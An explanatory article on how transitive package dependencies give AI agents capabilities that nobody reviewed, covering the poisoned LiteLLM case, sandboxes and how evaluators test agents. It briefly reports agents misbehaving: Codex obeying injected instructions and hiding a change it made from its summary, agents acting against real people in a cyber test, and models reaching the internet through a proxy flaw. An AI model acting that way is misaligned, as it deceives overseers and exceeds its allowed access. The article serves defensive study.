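# How transitive dependencies can give AI agents unreviewed capabilities

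## Packages, dependency graphs and an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it read files, run commands, search the web and send messages. Most of that software comes as packages, bundles of code that other people publish for reuse, and a package often needs other packages to work. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes a case from March 2026 in which the code editor Cursor automatically started a tool server on an engineer's laptop. The server needed a package the engineer had not asked for, LiteLLM, and a helper program downloaded the newest release. Attackers had uploaded that release minutes earlier, and it contained code for stealing passwords and keys.

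### From a few names to a full installation

Programmers share packages through a registry, a central store of published code. Python's main registry is PyPI, JavaScript's is npm and Rust's is crates.io. Go has no registry, and its packages come straight from code repositories such as GitHub. A package manager, such as pip or uv for Python, fetches and installs packages. It starts from the dependency specification, a short file in which a developer names the packages that a project uses. The developer can give each package one exact version (pinning), a version range, or no version, in which case the manager usually takes the latest compatible release (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025, *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*).

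In one real example, the project modelina, which generates data models, requires the package json-schema-ref-parser in the range ^11.1.0, meaning version 11.1.0 or any later version below 12. The package manager, also named npm, picked release 11.1.1 from the registry. That release's own specification requires the package ono in the range ^7.1.3, so npm also had to find a version of ono, and then of whatever ono requires. A package that a project names itself, like json-schema-ref-parser, is a direct dependency, while one that is included because another dependency requires it, like ono, is a transitive dependency.

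The search ends when every dependency of the chosen packages has been included. The developer of modelina has picked a few of the names and version ranges, and developers of other packages have picked the rest. The result also depends on the date, because a range that yields 11.1.1 one month may yield a newer release the next.

In a fresh resolution, the package manager queries the registry to determine which versions to fetch. It can instead install from a lockfile, a file it writes after a resolution to record the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency, usually with a checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) treats the checksums as essential. By that standard, the output of the widely used command `pip freeze` is not a lockfile, because it lists only names and versions.

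Packages are often installed without fixed versions. PyPI compared LiteLLM's usual traffic with downloads of its poisoned releases in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined them. It estimated that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and took the newest release. The estimate assumes that traffic in those hours was ordinary. Default settings probably contribute. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compares ten package ecosystems and lists Python's PyPI, Java's Maven and .NET's NuGet as the three without a lockfile by default.

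A lockfile makes an installation repeatable, but not necessarily safe. If the original resolution selected a bad release, every later installation from the lockfile will include it. Lockfiles also delay fixes, and developers interviewed by Gamage and colleagues listed delayed updates among the drawbacks.

### A small dependency graph

A hypothetical tool called report-tool downloads a PDF and extracts its text. Its specification lists two packages, http-client and pdf-reader. The http-client package depends on url-parser and certificates. The pdf-reader package also depends on url-parser, because PDFs can contain links, and on image-decoder. The image-decoder package depends on compression, which depends on platform-helper, which has no dependencies. So report-tool has two direct dependencies and five transitive ones.

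The dependency closure is everything a machine has installed or called once all dependencies have been followed to the end. For report-tool, it contains seven packages, counting url-parser once even though two packages depend on it. If http-client sent each address to an outside service for checking, that service would also belong to the closure, even though nobody installs it.

Depth is the number of steps from a package to its most distant dependency. The longest route here runs from report-tool through pdf-reader, image-decoder and compression to platform-helper, so report-tool has a depth of four. A reader of the specification sees only the first step of that route.

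The amplification factor is the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones. Arafat's formula puts a floor under the divisor, so that a project with no direct dependencies does not force a division by zero:

amplification factor = transitive dependencies ÷ max(direct dependencies, 1)

For report-tool the result is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. The factor describes how much a specification understates an installation, but it is a poor guide to the installation's size. If the developer adds url-parser to the specification, there are three direct dependencies and four transitive ones, and the factor drops to about 1.3, even though the same seven packages are installed.

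Whether a package is a direct or transitive dependency also varies with the starting point. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, which it was from the editor's side. For the maintainers of any package that names LiteLLM in its specification, it is a direct dependency, and they could have pinned it.

### When package code runs

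Package code does nothing until a program executes it. This can happen at four points: during installation, when the language's interpreter starts, on import, and when other code calls it.

Code can run at installation because some packages need preparation, such as compiling a component for the user's machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) covers seven ecosystems and presents a working example of each attack technique it describes. Rust's package manager compiles and runs a package's build script. The Python installer pip runs a package's setup.py when installing from source, but it runs no code from a pre-built package, which it prefers where one exists. Go executes no package code at installation.

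JavaScript's npm install command long ran scripts from every transitive dependency by default, according to GitHub's statement in The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Version 12 of npm reversed this in July 2026, and dependencies' scripts now run only if the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the approvals go into the project's package.json file, with a separate setting for global installations and for npx, a command that fetches and runs a package in one step. Older versions of npm still run the scripts unless someone has changed their settings.

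The second occasion arises only in languages such as Python, where a program called an interpreter runs the code. A package can place a .pth file in Python's package folder, and any line that begins with "import" runs each time Python starts. *bpo-33944* (2019) added a note to Python's documentation warning that this happens whether or not anyone uses the module. The poisoned LiteLLM release that FutureSearch found worked this way, so a ban on installation scripts would not have stopped it.

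Python is changing how packages run code at startup. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed .start files, which name a function to run at startup instead of containing a line of arbitrary code. This gives auditors a named function to read. The Python 3.15 documentation includes these files, and version 3.18 will ignore the old import lines. In the discussion of *PEP 829*, however, Python's Steering Council asked for an explicit acknowledgement that the broader threat is unchanged, because a malicious package can still run code at startup once it is installed.

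When a program imports, or loads, a package, Python executes the package's \_\_init\_\_.py file, and JavaScript executes its entry file, often index.js. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) treats import as a trigger for malicious code, separate from installation and normal running. Ladisa and colleagues point out that in JavaScript, Python and Ruby the code runs even if the program never uses what it imported. An imported package can also import others. If report-tool imports pdf-reader, and pdf-reader imports image-decoder, then image-decoder's startup code runs before report-tool opens a PDF.

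All other package code, including most legitimate code, runs only when a program calls it. This gives attackers the most places to hide malicious code, since they can use any function, but the code runs only if the victim's program calls that function. Ladisa and colleagues suggest this may explain why so much malware runs at installation. Tests can miss malicious code for the same reason. If none of the PDFs in a test contains a picture, most of image-decoder never runs, and the test gives no information about what that code does.

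### The layers of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text. The agent program, such as Cursor or Claude Code, gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. When the model's output requests a tool, the agent program runs it and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the task is done. The declared toolset is the set of tools that an agent's developers or testers list as available to it.

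Some tools are part of the agent program. Others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the protocol's documentation, the agent program is the "host", and it creates one client for each server. A server may be a process on the same machine or a remote service. The design aims to keep servers from reading the whole conversation or inspecting one another, but this restriction applies to messages passing through the protocol. A local server is still a program on the user's computer, and its access to files and networks depends on how the user runs it.

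In the protocol, a "capability" is a protocol feature that a server or client declares it supports, such as tools or prompt templates. In what follows, as elsewhere in software security, a capability is a class of operation that code can perform, such as reading files, using the network or starting a process. A tester who knows only that a server supports tools knows nothing about the packages those tools depend on.

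Agent skills give an agent instructions and sometimes code. Anthropic's engineers describe the simplest skill as a directory containing a file named SKILL.md. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill so it can judge when each is relevant. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* lists scripts among a skill's optional contents. These scripts can import packages, so a skill that appears to contain only instructions may have a dependency closure.

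Nearly every layer therefore depends on packages, including the agent program, each MCP server, and any skill with scripts. Gumbley and Ryan note in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that a coding assistant may also install dependencies during a task. They advise developers to vet MCP servers as carefully as they vet libraries.

A remote server runs its packages on the operator's machine instead of the user's. FutureSearch switched to one after the LiteLLM incident so that a poisoned dependency could no longer reach the files on a user's laptop. However, an outside tester usually cannot list the packages on the operator's machine, and those packages still handle whatever data the agent sends.

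### Servers that install themselves at start

Many local MCP servers have no separate installation step. The agent program's configuration contains a command, usually uvx for Python or npx for JavaScript, that downloads the server, resolves its dependencies and starts it. An example in the Model Context Protocol documentation starts a file-access server with npx, the option -y and the package name, without a version number. The -y option approves the installation of missing packages in advance. Leaving it out may make no difference because, according to the npm documentation, npx applies it automatically when no terminal is attached, as is typically the case when one program launches another in the background.

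Astral, the company that makes uvx, explains in its documentation page *Tools* that the command takes the latest version of a server on first use and then reuses a stored copy until someone clears or refreshes the store or asks for a different version. The same server may therefore run unchanged for months on a laptop, but a machine that begins each job with an empty disk fetches the latest version at every start. Willison describes this problem on GitHub's automation service in *Using uvx in GitHub Actions in a cache-friendly way*, and solves it by setting a cut-off date for releases and keeping the stored copy between runs.

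Temporary machines of that kind are also well suited to testing agents. An agent tested on Monday and deployed on Thursday can run different code even if its configuration files are identical. Pinning the server's own version reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it, because the server's dependencies may still be specified as version ranges. Someone who pinned report-tool to version 1.0 would get the same report-tool each time, but possibly a new version of platform-helper, four steps down the dependency graph.

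A tester who examines an agent with report-tool sees one line in the declared toolset, something like "fetch a report and return its text". The tester can check that the description is accurate, try hostile inputs and watch what the model does with the results. But the code behind that line comes from seven packages, and each may be able to read files, use the network or start processes in ways the description does not mention. An unreviewed capability is one that is present in the dependency closure but that no reviewer of the declared toolset considered. Most are probably harmless, since a package that can open a network connection generally does so for a legitimate purpose. The question is how much it matters that a review of the declared toolset misses them.

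## How a dependency can change what an agent is able to do

A dependency can change an agent by adding code that the agent may call, code that runs without the agent calling it, or access to an outside service and the credentials for it. One package may do all three. A test of the declared toolset is much more likely to detect a new tool than to detect code that runs by itself.

### New tools, automatic code and outside services

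The set of tools an agent can call may grow while its configuration stays the same, because an agent program gets the list of a server's tools from the MCP server itself. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that accepting a server therefore means accepting every tool it lists, now or later. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a remote server whose update adds a tool called delete_repository. Almost all agent programs would offer the new tool to the model at once, without asking the user. A tester who requested the tool list again would at least see the new name.

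A tool's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, imagine a skill called invoice-pay that a user has authorized to make one payment. The skill's folder and signature stay the same, but the skill accepts newer versions of a helper called bank-wire. When the agent calls the skill as usual, the next version of the helper contacts an analytics service and changes the recipient before submitting the payment.

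Code that runs at installation, when the interpreter starts or on import needs no tool call, so the model cannot refuse it and it does not appear in a transcript of the model's tool calls. The malicious code in the LiteLLM release, for example, ran whenever Python started. Version 12 of npm blocks installation scripts and no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the project allows it, according to GitHub. Neither change affects code that runs on import.

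Access to an outside service usually requires a key. Local MCP servers run under the user's identity and inherit the process environment, as *Exposed by Design* (2026) explains. That environment is a set of named values where programs often look for their keys, and every package in the server can read it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts MCP servers with Android, where the operating system checks each app's access to the camera or location. Each MCP server has to provide its own checks. Some have none, and many ask for authorization once and then store the credentials for later requests. A dependency that uses these credentials can act in the user's online accounts, and a sandbox on the laptop can't control what it does there.

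### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is permission that code has because of where it runs, not because anyone granted it to that code specifically. In most languages, every package in a process has that process's full authority. A text formatter doesn't need internet access, but it can open a network connection if the process can.

Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript outside a browser, gives dependencies full access to files and the network by default. Its rival Deno grants a program no access until the user allows it, which Deno's *Security and permissions* presents as a major difference between the two. But Deno gives all code on the same thread the same permissions, whichever package it comes from, so a formatter also receives any permission the user granted for a calendar library. Node.js now has optional permissions, which also apply to the whole process. Node.js' *Permissions*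 compares them to a seat belt for trusted code and warns that malicious code can bypass them.

*PermRust* (2025) names the languages Joule, E and Pony as exceptions. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes the principle behind such designs. Code can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, received at creation or from other code. Under that rule, the formatter would receive only a piece of text and could not reach the network.

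Capability and authority are therefore different. The formatter's code may contain no network operation today, so it lacks the capability to open a connection, but its process already has the authority. The next release could add a line that opens one without anyone having to approve a new permission. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) recommends a similar separation for agent skills, between the capabilities their authors claim and the permissions the runtime enforces.

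A dependency that runs inside a flawless sandbox can do only what the sandbox allows, but dependencies often run outside it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP servers, which run unconstrained on the user's machine. To restrict MCP servers as well, the user has to run the whole agent program inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

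Even inside a well-placed sandbox, a dependency can use permissions that nobody intended any declared tool to use. The shell sandbox described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lets commands read the entire computer by default, except for certain denied directories. Every package that a command loads has the same access, even if the command only tidies the files of one project and needs almost none of it.

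### A formula for unreviewed capability

Unreviewed capability can be written as a set:

U = ( ⋃ C(p) ∖ R ) ∩ E, for every p in D

- D is the dependency closure of the agent's tools, including the tools' own code, and p is any one item in it.
- C(p) is the set of capabilities that p has. The sign ⋃ pools these sets over the whole closure.
- R is the set of capabilities that reviewers considered, and ∖ removes them from the pool.
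- E is the set of operations that the environment permits, which is the agent's authority. The sign ∩ keeps only what is in both sets.
- U is the unreviewed capability that remains.

The result depends on how specific the entries in R are. Suppose an agent has a calendar tool and a document reader, and its reviewers accepted that the calendar tool uses the network. If R contains only the word "network", the formula also removes any network capability in the document reader, which no reviewer considered. Each entry should therefore name both a tool and an operation. Bhardwaj adds an access level by pairing each of eight resource types, such as files, the network or the shell, with one of four levels (none, read, write or admin). A reviewer can then accept reading files without also accepting writing them.

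Bhardwaj's own check, which is similar to the formula, infers a skill's capabilities from its contents and flags any that exceed what the author declared. MCP servers declare the form of a tool's inputs and outputs but not the resources it needs, so their reviewers have no such declaration to compare against and have to compile R themselves.

C(p) is harder to establish because code can assemble a command or a web address while running. If nobody can determine what the packages do, the cautious assumption is that each can do anything. The formula then simplifies to U = E ∖ R, which is everything the environment permits that no reviewer considered. That set is larger than necessary, but a tester can work it out without identifying any packages.

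A union also does not show what capabilities can do in combination. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden goal alone, may reach it together if the goal requires one capability from each. A common example is the ability to read private documents combined with the ability to open network connections, which together allow a leak. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most of these steps are presumably harmless, such as booking a trip, so the figure measures how common combinations are, not how often they are dangerous. But a short list in U does not guarantee a small risk, because an unreviewed capability may become dangerous when combined with just one reviewed capability.

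### One agent in four environments

Suppose the calendar tool and the document reader run in one process. The calendar tool reads and changes a calendar file and, if it has a connection, uses a stored key to sync the file with an online provider. The document reader opens files in one folder and returns their text. Reviewers considered only these operations.

A package several steps down the document reader's dependency graph can start processes. It needs to do this to run a separate converter program when someone opens a file in an old format. C(p) for this package is "start processes", R has no such entry for the document reader, and E permits it in all four environments. U therefore contains "start processes" in all four, but the consequences differ between environments.

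| Environment | What the declared tools allow | What the package adds |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Reading documents and changing the local calendar | Running any installed program, for instance to alter or delete documents; nothing leaves the machine |
| Allowlisted network, calendar provider only | The same, plus synchronizing the calendar | Running a transfer program that copies documents into the user's online calendar, where an invitation can pass them on |
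| Open network | The same, since the tools contact only the provider | Downloading and running new programs, and sending documents or the key anywhere |
| Shell and open network | Any command that the model requests | No new class of operation, but a way to run commands that bypasses the model and its permission prompts |

These are possibilities, and the package would normally only convert old files. Harm requires either a malicious release or a bug, such as code that treats part of a malicious document as a command. A malicious release could do much of this without starting a process, because ambient authority lets its own code use the files and the network. The ability to start processes matters more when the attacker controls only a document, because a bug in handling that document can then let the attacker run any program on the machine.

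An agent's network restrictions may not apply while its environment is being set up. In cloud tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, setup scripts run with full internet access before the agent starts, and access is then off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. A package that runs code during setup therefore has internet access that the agent lacks by default.

Whether an allowlist also restricts new processes depends on what enforces it. If the operating system does, as in Claude Code's sandbox, any process that a command starts inherits the same limits. Limits enforced by a language runtime may not carry over. Deno warns that a new process runs with its own permissions, outside the restrictions on the program that started it, and advises users to treat permission to start processes as equivalent to full access. On a machine with an open connection, the package in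 the example could therefore bypass a runtime's network allowlist by starting a new process.

The length of the allowlist matters too. The example allows a single provider, but OpenAI's preset list for fetching dependencies has about 70 domains, including github.com and google.com. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can let data be sent out. Anthropic's proxy also filters requests by hostname without inspecting the encrypted traffic, so code may be able to reach a forbidden host by giving a permitted name.

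### "A shell can already do all this"

An agent with a shell and an open internet connection can already read files, download programs and send data anywhere on the internet, so a package that can start processes may add little to what it can do.

OpenAI used similar reasoning in reply to a security report from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, testers gave Codex a project with a malicious dependency and no internet access. When the project ran, the dependency wrote a file of instructions for the agent. Codex followed them, adding a five-minute delay to the program and omitting the delay from its summary of the changes. OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. NVIDIA called the assessment fair, since a malicious package can already run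 code, but argued that redirecting the agent was a new form of that risk.

The objection is correct about the worst case. If a tester assumes that an agent with a shell might run any command, and limits the environment accordingly, a longer list of packages changes nothing. The formula gives the same result when R contains bare operations, because reviewers of a shell have already considered starting processes, using the network and reading files.

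Many agents, however, have no shell. In the calendar example, the package adds the most capability when the network is open, because it can download and run anything, while the declared tools contact only one provider. Agents with a shell often lack open network access. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI doesn't give it to its own Codex agents. The company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

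The objection also doesn't account for stored credentials, because a tool server may hold keys that the agent's shell cannot reach. With only Claude Code's built-in sandbox switched on, a package in a local MCP server has more authority than the commands the model runs, because the sandbox contains the commands but not the server. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends keeping third-party keys out of the agent's environment and having a separate program, a credential broker, add them to approved requests. A package then cannot copy the key, although it can presumably still make any request that the broker approves.

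The objection also leaves out the fact that different parties control the model and the package. A shell makes an action possible, but the model determines whether it happens, and safety tests are meant to measure that. A package's author is a third party with their own aims, so a package might copy a user's keys the first time it loads, even if the model on the same machine declined to do so in a thousand tests. Permission prompts don't prevent this, because they apply to the model's tool calls, not to processes that a package starts. The fourth environment is therefore different, even though it makes no additional operations possible.

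### Seeking a capability and carrying one

An agent seeks extra capability when its model requests it. *Δτ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, includes a tool called explore_capabilities, which the model can call when its available tools clearly don't suffice. A manager then searches a larger catalogue and makes more tools available. The model in Claude Code can similarly request more authority. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can ask to run it outside. The user must approve the request, and an administrator can disable the option. A tester can count these requests in both systems.

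An agent can have a capability without having requested it. The calendar agent would be able to start processes even if its model never mentioned one. A model looking for a way to run a program might use this ability, but it would first have to discover that an old document format triggers the converter.

The evidence about packages concerns what dependencies bring with them. In the LiteLLM case, the editor started the server automatically, and nothing suggests that a model was trying to gain access to anything. Dependency counts describe the software on a machine but don't show what a model tends to do with it.

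Dependencies also often have capabilities that they don't use. *ZTDJAVA* (Amusuo, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) examined 103 dependencies in nine Java applications and found that 46 could read files and 15 could run shell commands. When the applications ran, four of the dependencies read a file and none ran a command. Those runs used standard benchmark workloads, so an unusual input might have caused more dependencies to use these capabilities.

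## What a safety test with a fixed list of tools assumes

A containment test checks whether an agent can reach or change anything outside the environment its testers set. A control evaluation checks whether the safeguards around a model would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. In both cases, testers run an agent for a limited time in an environment they built, then draw a conclusion about agents that other people will run elsewhere. They may assume that the agent can do only what its declared tools allow, so if those tools only read documents and change a calendar, they would test only those actions.

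A safety conclusion that relies on a fixed list of tools applies to deployment only if four conditions hold. The list must cover everything the environment lets the agent do. The deployed system must have the same direct and transitive dependencies as the tested one. Nothing can be added during the run, and the packages must behave as they did in the test. Any of these conditions can fail without a change to the list of tools.

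### Where packages sit in a test environment

Much of the public documentation on test environments comes from two evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models. METR, a nonprofit that studies what advanced models can do, built its own platform on top of Inspect, and its *Hawk* software runs Inspect tests on cloud machines.

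When a model requests a tool, Inspect carries out the action in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits access to outside systems and data. Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025). AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt these sandboxes.

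A test therefore involves at least two sets of packages. In METR's platform, a program called the runner, which manages the test and calls the model, has its own Python packages and an open internet connection. The sandbox starts from a container image, a stored copy of the programs, packages and other files it needs, and has no internet access unless someone grants it. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* classes the runner as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted, which puts all of the runner's dependencies on the trusted side, whoever wrote them.

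### The declared list covers what the environment can do

The document reader in the earlier example broke this condition because one of its packages could start other programs. Services outside the test machine can break it too. Some model providers run tools on their computers, including web search, code execution and connections to remote MCP servers. The sandbox's network rules do not apply to these tools, so METR's *Isolation Levels* advises users to treat enabling one as granting network access. A tester who blocked the sandbox's network access and listed only the tools inside it could still be testing an agent that searches the web.

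METR's platform rejects requests for such tools at its stricter isolation level if the operator has turned that restriction on. It then also rejects requests that give an image or file as a URL, presumably because the provider's servers would fetch it.

An environment can also contain information that no tool description mentions. AISI ran the agent program OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only outside connections were internal proxies to language models, and prompted it to learn what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure. Some of the clues were domain names in network settings and security certificates. A reviewer who read only the list of tools could hardly have predicted these findings.

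METR addresses part of the problem by keeping a closed list of sandbox settings. If an upgrade introduces a new setting, the platform refuses that setting until someone reviews it. The list controls how a task configures its sandbox, but not what the packages inside it can do.

### The tested closure is the deployed closure

A test and a deployment can use different packages because they get them from different places. METR's clusters use lightly modified copies of Inspect, but the setting that selects those copies is not part of the package METR publishes on PyPI. Someone who installs the platform from PyPI and runs a test locally gets the standard Inspect, so their run can execute different code from a run on METR's clusters even if both use the same configuration file. METR describes getting the standard version as expected and fine for normal use, and it probably makes no difference to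 most results.

The code that a test installs can also depend on the date of the run. If a configuration takes a package directly from a Git repository without fixing the version, each run installs the newest one. METR's *Running Evaluations* warns that two runs of the same configuration "can silently use different code". METR recommends naming a commit, a saved state of the repository with a 40-character identifier. A tag, such as v1.2, is easier to read, but someone can move it to other code.

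Pinning a package to a commit fixes its own code but not the versions of its dependencies. METR's platform also pins Inspect itself, so if a task's package requires a newer version, the installation fails instead of silently upgrading Inspect.

When an outside evaluator runs the test, the tested closure may differ from the deployed one from the start. METR's example configurations run a model inside an agent program that METR wrote, while the model's customers will use Cursor, Claude Code or something of their own. The result is evidence about the model, and only indirectly about any particular installation. Remote MCP servers add to the difference because their operators can change them after the test.

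### Nothing is added during the run

An agent with a shell and access to a registry can extend its own closure. If it installs report-tool halfway through a task, it adds that package and its seven dependencies after the testers have examined the environment. The model may choose a different package in another run, so the closure can differ between runs of the same test.

Coding agents often add packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by agents. These contained 53,277 dependency changes, 45% of which added a dependency. The figures describe ordinary programming work, but an agent in a safety test may have less reason or opportunity to install anything.

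Singla and colleagues also point out that benchmarks of this kind of work mostly check whether the finished code runs and passes its tests. They treat the choice of packages as incidental, so a good score doesn't show whether the agent added any. The benchmark they propose would start each task from a fixed snapshot of the project and install dependencies under controlled conditions. It would also check records of what ran to confirm that the code actually used an existing dependency.

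Tasks can bring in code as well. METR's *Eval Set Config Reference* includes a field for repositories that a task downloads while it runs. Declaring a repository there lets the platform apply its access rules, but the platform ignores any version given, so the field records where the code came from but doesn't fix which version the task receives.

### Packages behave in deployment as they did in the test

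The same package can have different effects in different environments. Suppose image-decoder sends a usage report to its maker whenever it starts. In METR's stricter sandbox, a connection to a host that nobody has allowed fails inside the run, and the platform raises no error. If image-decoder ignores the failure, the tester may not notice that it tried to send the report.

Deployed agents often have more access than they had in the test. In its guidance on sandboxes for agents, the University of Cambridge suggests starting with a network profile that permits common development services and blocks everything else. If image-decoder sends its usage report to one of the permitted services, the same version that sent nothing in the test will send the report in deployment.

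The credentials a package can reach can also differ between a test and real use. METR keeps model keys out of the sandbox, so a package that searched there for them would find none. On a user's laptop, a local MCP server inherits the process environment, which may contain several.

Strong sandboxes also prevent some software from working. Some installations of METR's platform run each part of the sandbox in a small virtual machine. Programs built for 32-bit processors do not start there by default, and the Chromium browser cannot use its built-in sandbox. If the document reader's converter were a 32-bit program, it would work normally on many ordinary computers but fail in every test on such a machine, so the testers would not see what it does.

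### Claims about tools and claims about boundaries

The absence of a network tool from an agent's tool list doesn't establish that no traffic leaves the machine. That depends on the machine's boundary, regardless of which tools are listed. AISI's sandboxing protocol makes a related distinction between three types of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts the model's tools or its ability to run code, host isolation protects the underlying machine, and network isolation controls contact with outside systems.

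The earlier formula for unreviewed capability, U = ( ⋃ C(p) ∖ R ) ∩ E, shows why changing packages affects the two claims differently. A new package may enlarge the part in brackets, but it does not change E, the operations that the environment permits. If E does not include sending traffic off the machine, then U cannot include it either, whatever packages are in the dependency closure, even ones that nobody has written yet.

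The claim about the tool list means only that none of the declared tools offers a network operation, and it places no limit on E. If E permits outgoing traffic, a single package that can open a connection is enough to put an unreviewed network capability in U.

Suppose an agent's only tool extracts text from PDFs on the same machine. A new release of a compression package, three levels down in the tool's dependencies, starts checking the internet for updates. The agent still has no network tool, but the machine now sends traffic. A firewall that blocks all outgoing connections would keep that traffic from leaving the machine, even if the tester didn't know about the new release.

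The same reasoning applies to credentials. Anthropic observes that if they never enter a sandbox, they cannot leak from it, whether the cause would have been a user, a model or an attacker. The argument also covers leaks that a dependency would have caused.

Once testers open PyPI so that an agent can install packages, they can claim only that the sandbox blocks traffic to other hosts. METR acknowledges that its sandbox networks do not stop an agent from sending data to an allowed host, such as through an upload to a package index. For named hosts, its newer proxy mostly allows only requests that fetch data, although METR notes that even these can carry some information out.

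A sandbox also restricts only the code running inside it. METR's runner is outside the sandbox, so closing the sandbox's network does not restrict the runner's packages. METR accepts that its checks cannot fully enforce a task's network rules if the runner is compromised, so the runner's dependencies are especially important.

The software that enforces a boundary can fail too. OpenAI (2026) ran cybersecurity tests in an environment where the network could be used only to install packages through an internal registry proxy, and models under test reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that proxy. A claim about the boundary therefore still holds when the packages inside it change, but may not hold if the software enforcing it has a flaw.

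According to OpenAI's technical report, the company now uses technical controls to block high-risk test workloads from direct internet access and from "transitive" access, which is access through another system that has a connection. These workloads can still use a cached internet service when a specific workflow needs it.

Finally, the deployment needs the same boundary as the test. A test on a machine without internet access can't show what network traffic an agent would generate on an engineer's laptop, even if both machines run identical packages.

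### What evaluators publish about their test environments

Evaluators describe their network rules in more detail than their package versions.

| | METR | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container images | Custom runner images need an explicit tag or digest; the platform refuses "latest" | No rule in the toolkit and playbook announcements | No details in its description of the test environment |
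| Package versions | A warning for Git packages without a fixed commit, and a one-week wait for most new registry releases | Reproducible evaluations as an aim, without details on versions | Internal package mirrors, without details on versions |
| Network policy | Closed by default, with hosts opened by name | Fine-grained controls, which AISI is now adding to its cyber tests as well | No direct or indirect internet for high-risk runs, apart from the cached service |
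| Installation during runs | Possible if the sandbox can reach a registry | Tool downloads deliberately allowed in a cyber test | Available through mirrors before the 2026 incident, for workloads that needed it |

A digest is a checksum of an image's contents, so it always identifies the same files. A tag can be reassigned to a different image, but METR's store for custom runner images prevents this. These rules concern the runner. METR's example sandbox images use tags, and one uses "latest" if the task gives no version. The examples show how to write a configuration and are not evidence of what METR uses in its own tests.

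METR's one-week wait applies to packages the runner installs, except Inspect and a small testing package. It would have kept out the poisoned LiteLLM releases, which PyPI quarantined within hours. METR does not describe a similar wait for packages an agent installs inside a sandbox.

METR also recommends that users generate the final sandbox settings before sensitive runs and manually confirm that these allow access only to the intended hosts, because its platform does not yet test the boundary automatically.

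None of these publications includes a lockfile for a test's transitive dependencies, and a reader of a published result usually cannot determine exactly which dependencies the evaluator tested. This isn't evidence of bad practice, since evaluators may keep lockfiles and image digests in internal records.

LatticeFlow AI's *Pinned Dependencies (Claude Managed Agent)*, a simple public check, passes an environment only if every package has an exact version. It covers six package managers, including pip and npm. It appears to examine the packages listed in the environment's configuration. If so, an environment could pass even if those packages' own dependencies are still specified as version ranges.

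### Tests that grant broad access or assume the worst

Some tests do not rely on a fixed toolset. AISI considers it hard to predict which tools a model will need, and in one cyber test it gave agents internet access so that they could download them. If a model completes an attack under such conditions, the finding that it is capable of the attack does not depend on a tool list, so it remains true when deployment adds packages.

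Containment tests can also avoid the assumption. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench (2026) measures whether agents can break out of containers. The objection from shell access applies if testers assume the worst case.

The reply is correct about these tests. Evaluators publish too little to show how often a safety conclusion rests on the tool list alone. Testers who grant broad access still need to consider what it permits. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge. No agent had escaped its sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had not anticipated that they would use it this way. It now plans to justify each grant of internet access and to limit in advance what a model could do beyond its task.

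A test that makes a worst-case assumption also applies only if the deployed agent runs under the same limits as in the test. Testers may assume that every package is hostile and show that nothing gets out of a closed sandbox, but that result doesn't cover a customer who runs the agent without the sandbox.

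## How large and how deep dependency graphs are

Published averages for the number of transitive dependencies per direct dependency range from less than one to about 50. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count, so a tester can't assume that one study's figure applies to an agent's tools.

### Ten ecosystems compared

Arafat's December 2025 study covers 500 popular projects, 50 from each of ten ecosystems. In Java's Maven, for example, these are the most downloaded packages, and in npm they are the packages with the most dependents. Arafat resolved each project's dependencies with its ecosystem's own package manager, in a clean environment with default settings, so the counts reflect version conflicts and platform differences as a real installation would. Arafat then calculated each project's amplification factor.

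| | Maven | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean direct dependencies | 5.4 | 30.9 | 4.2 |
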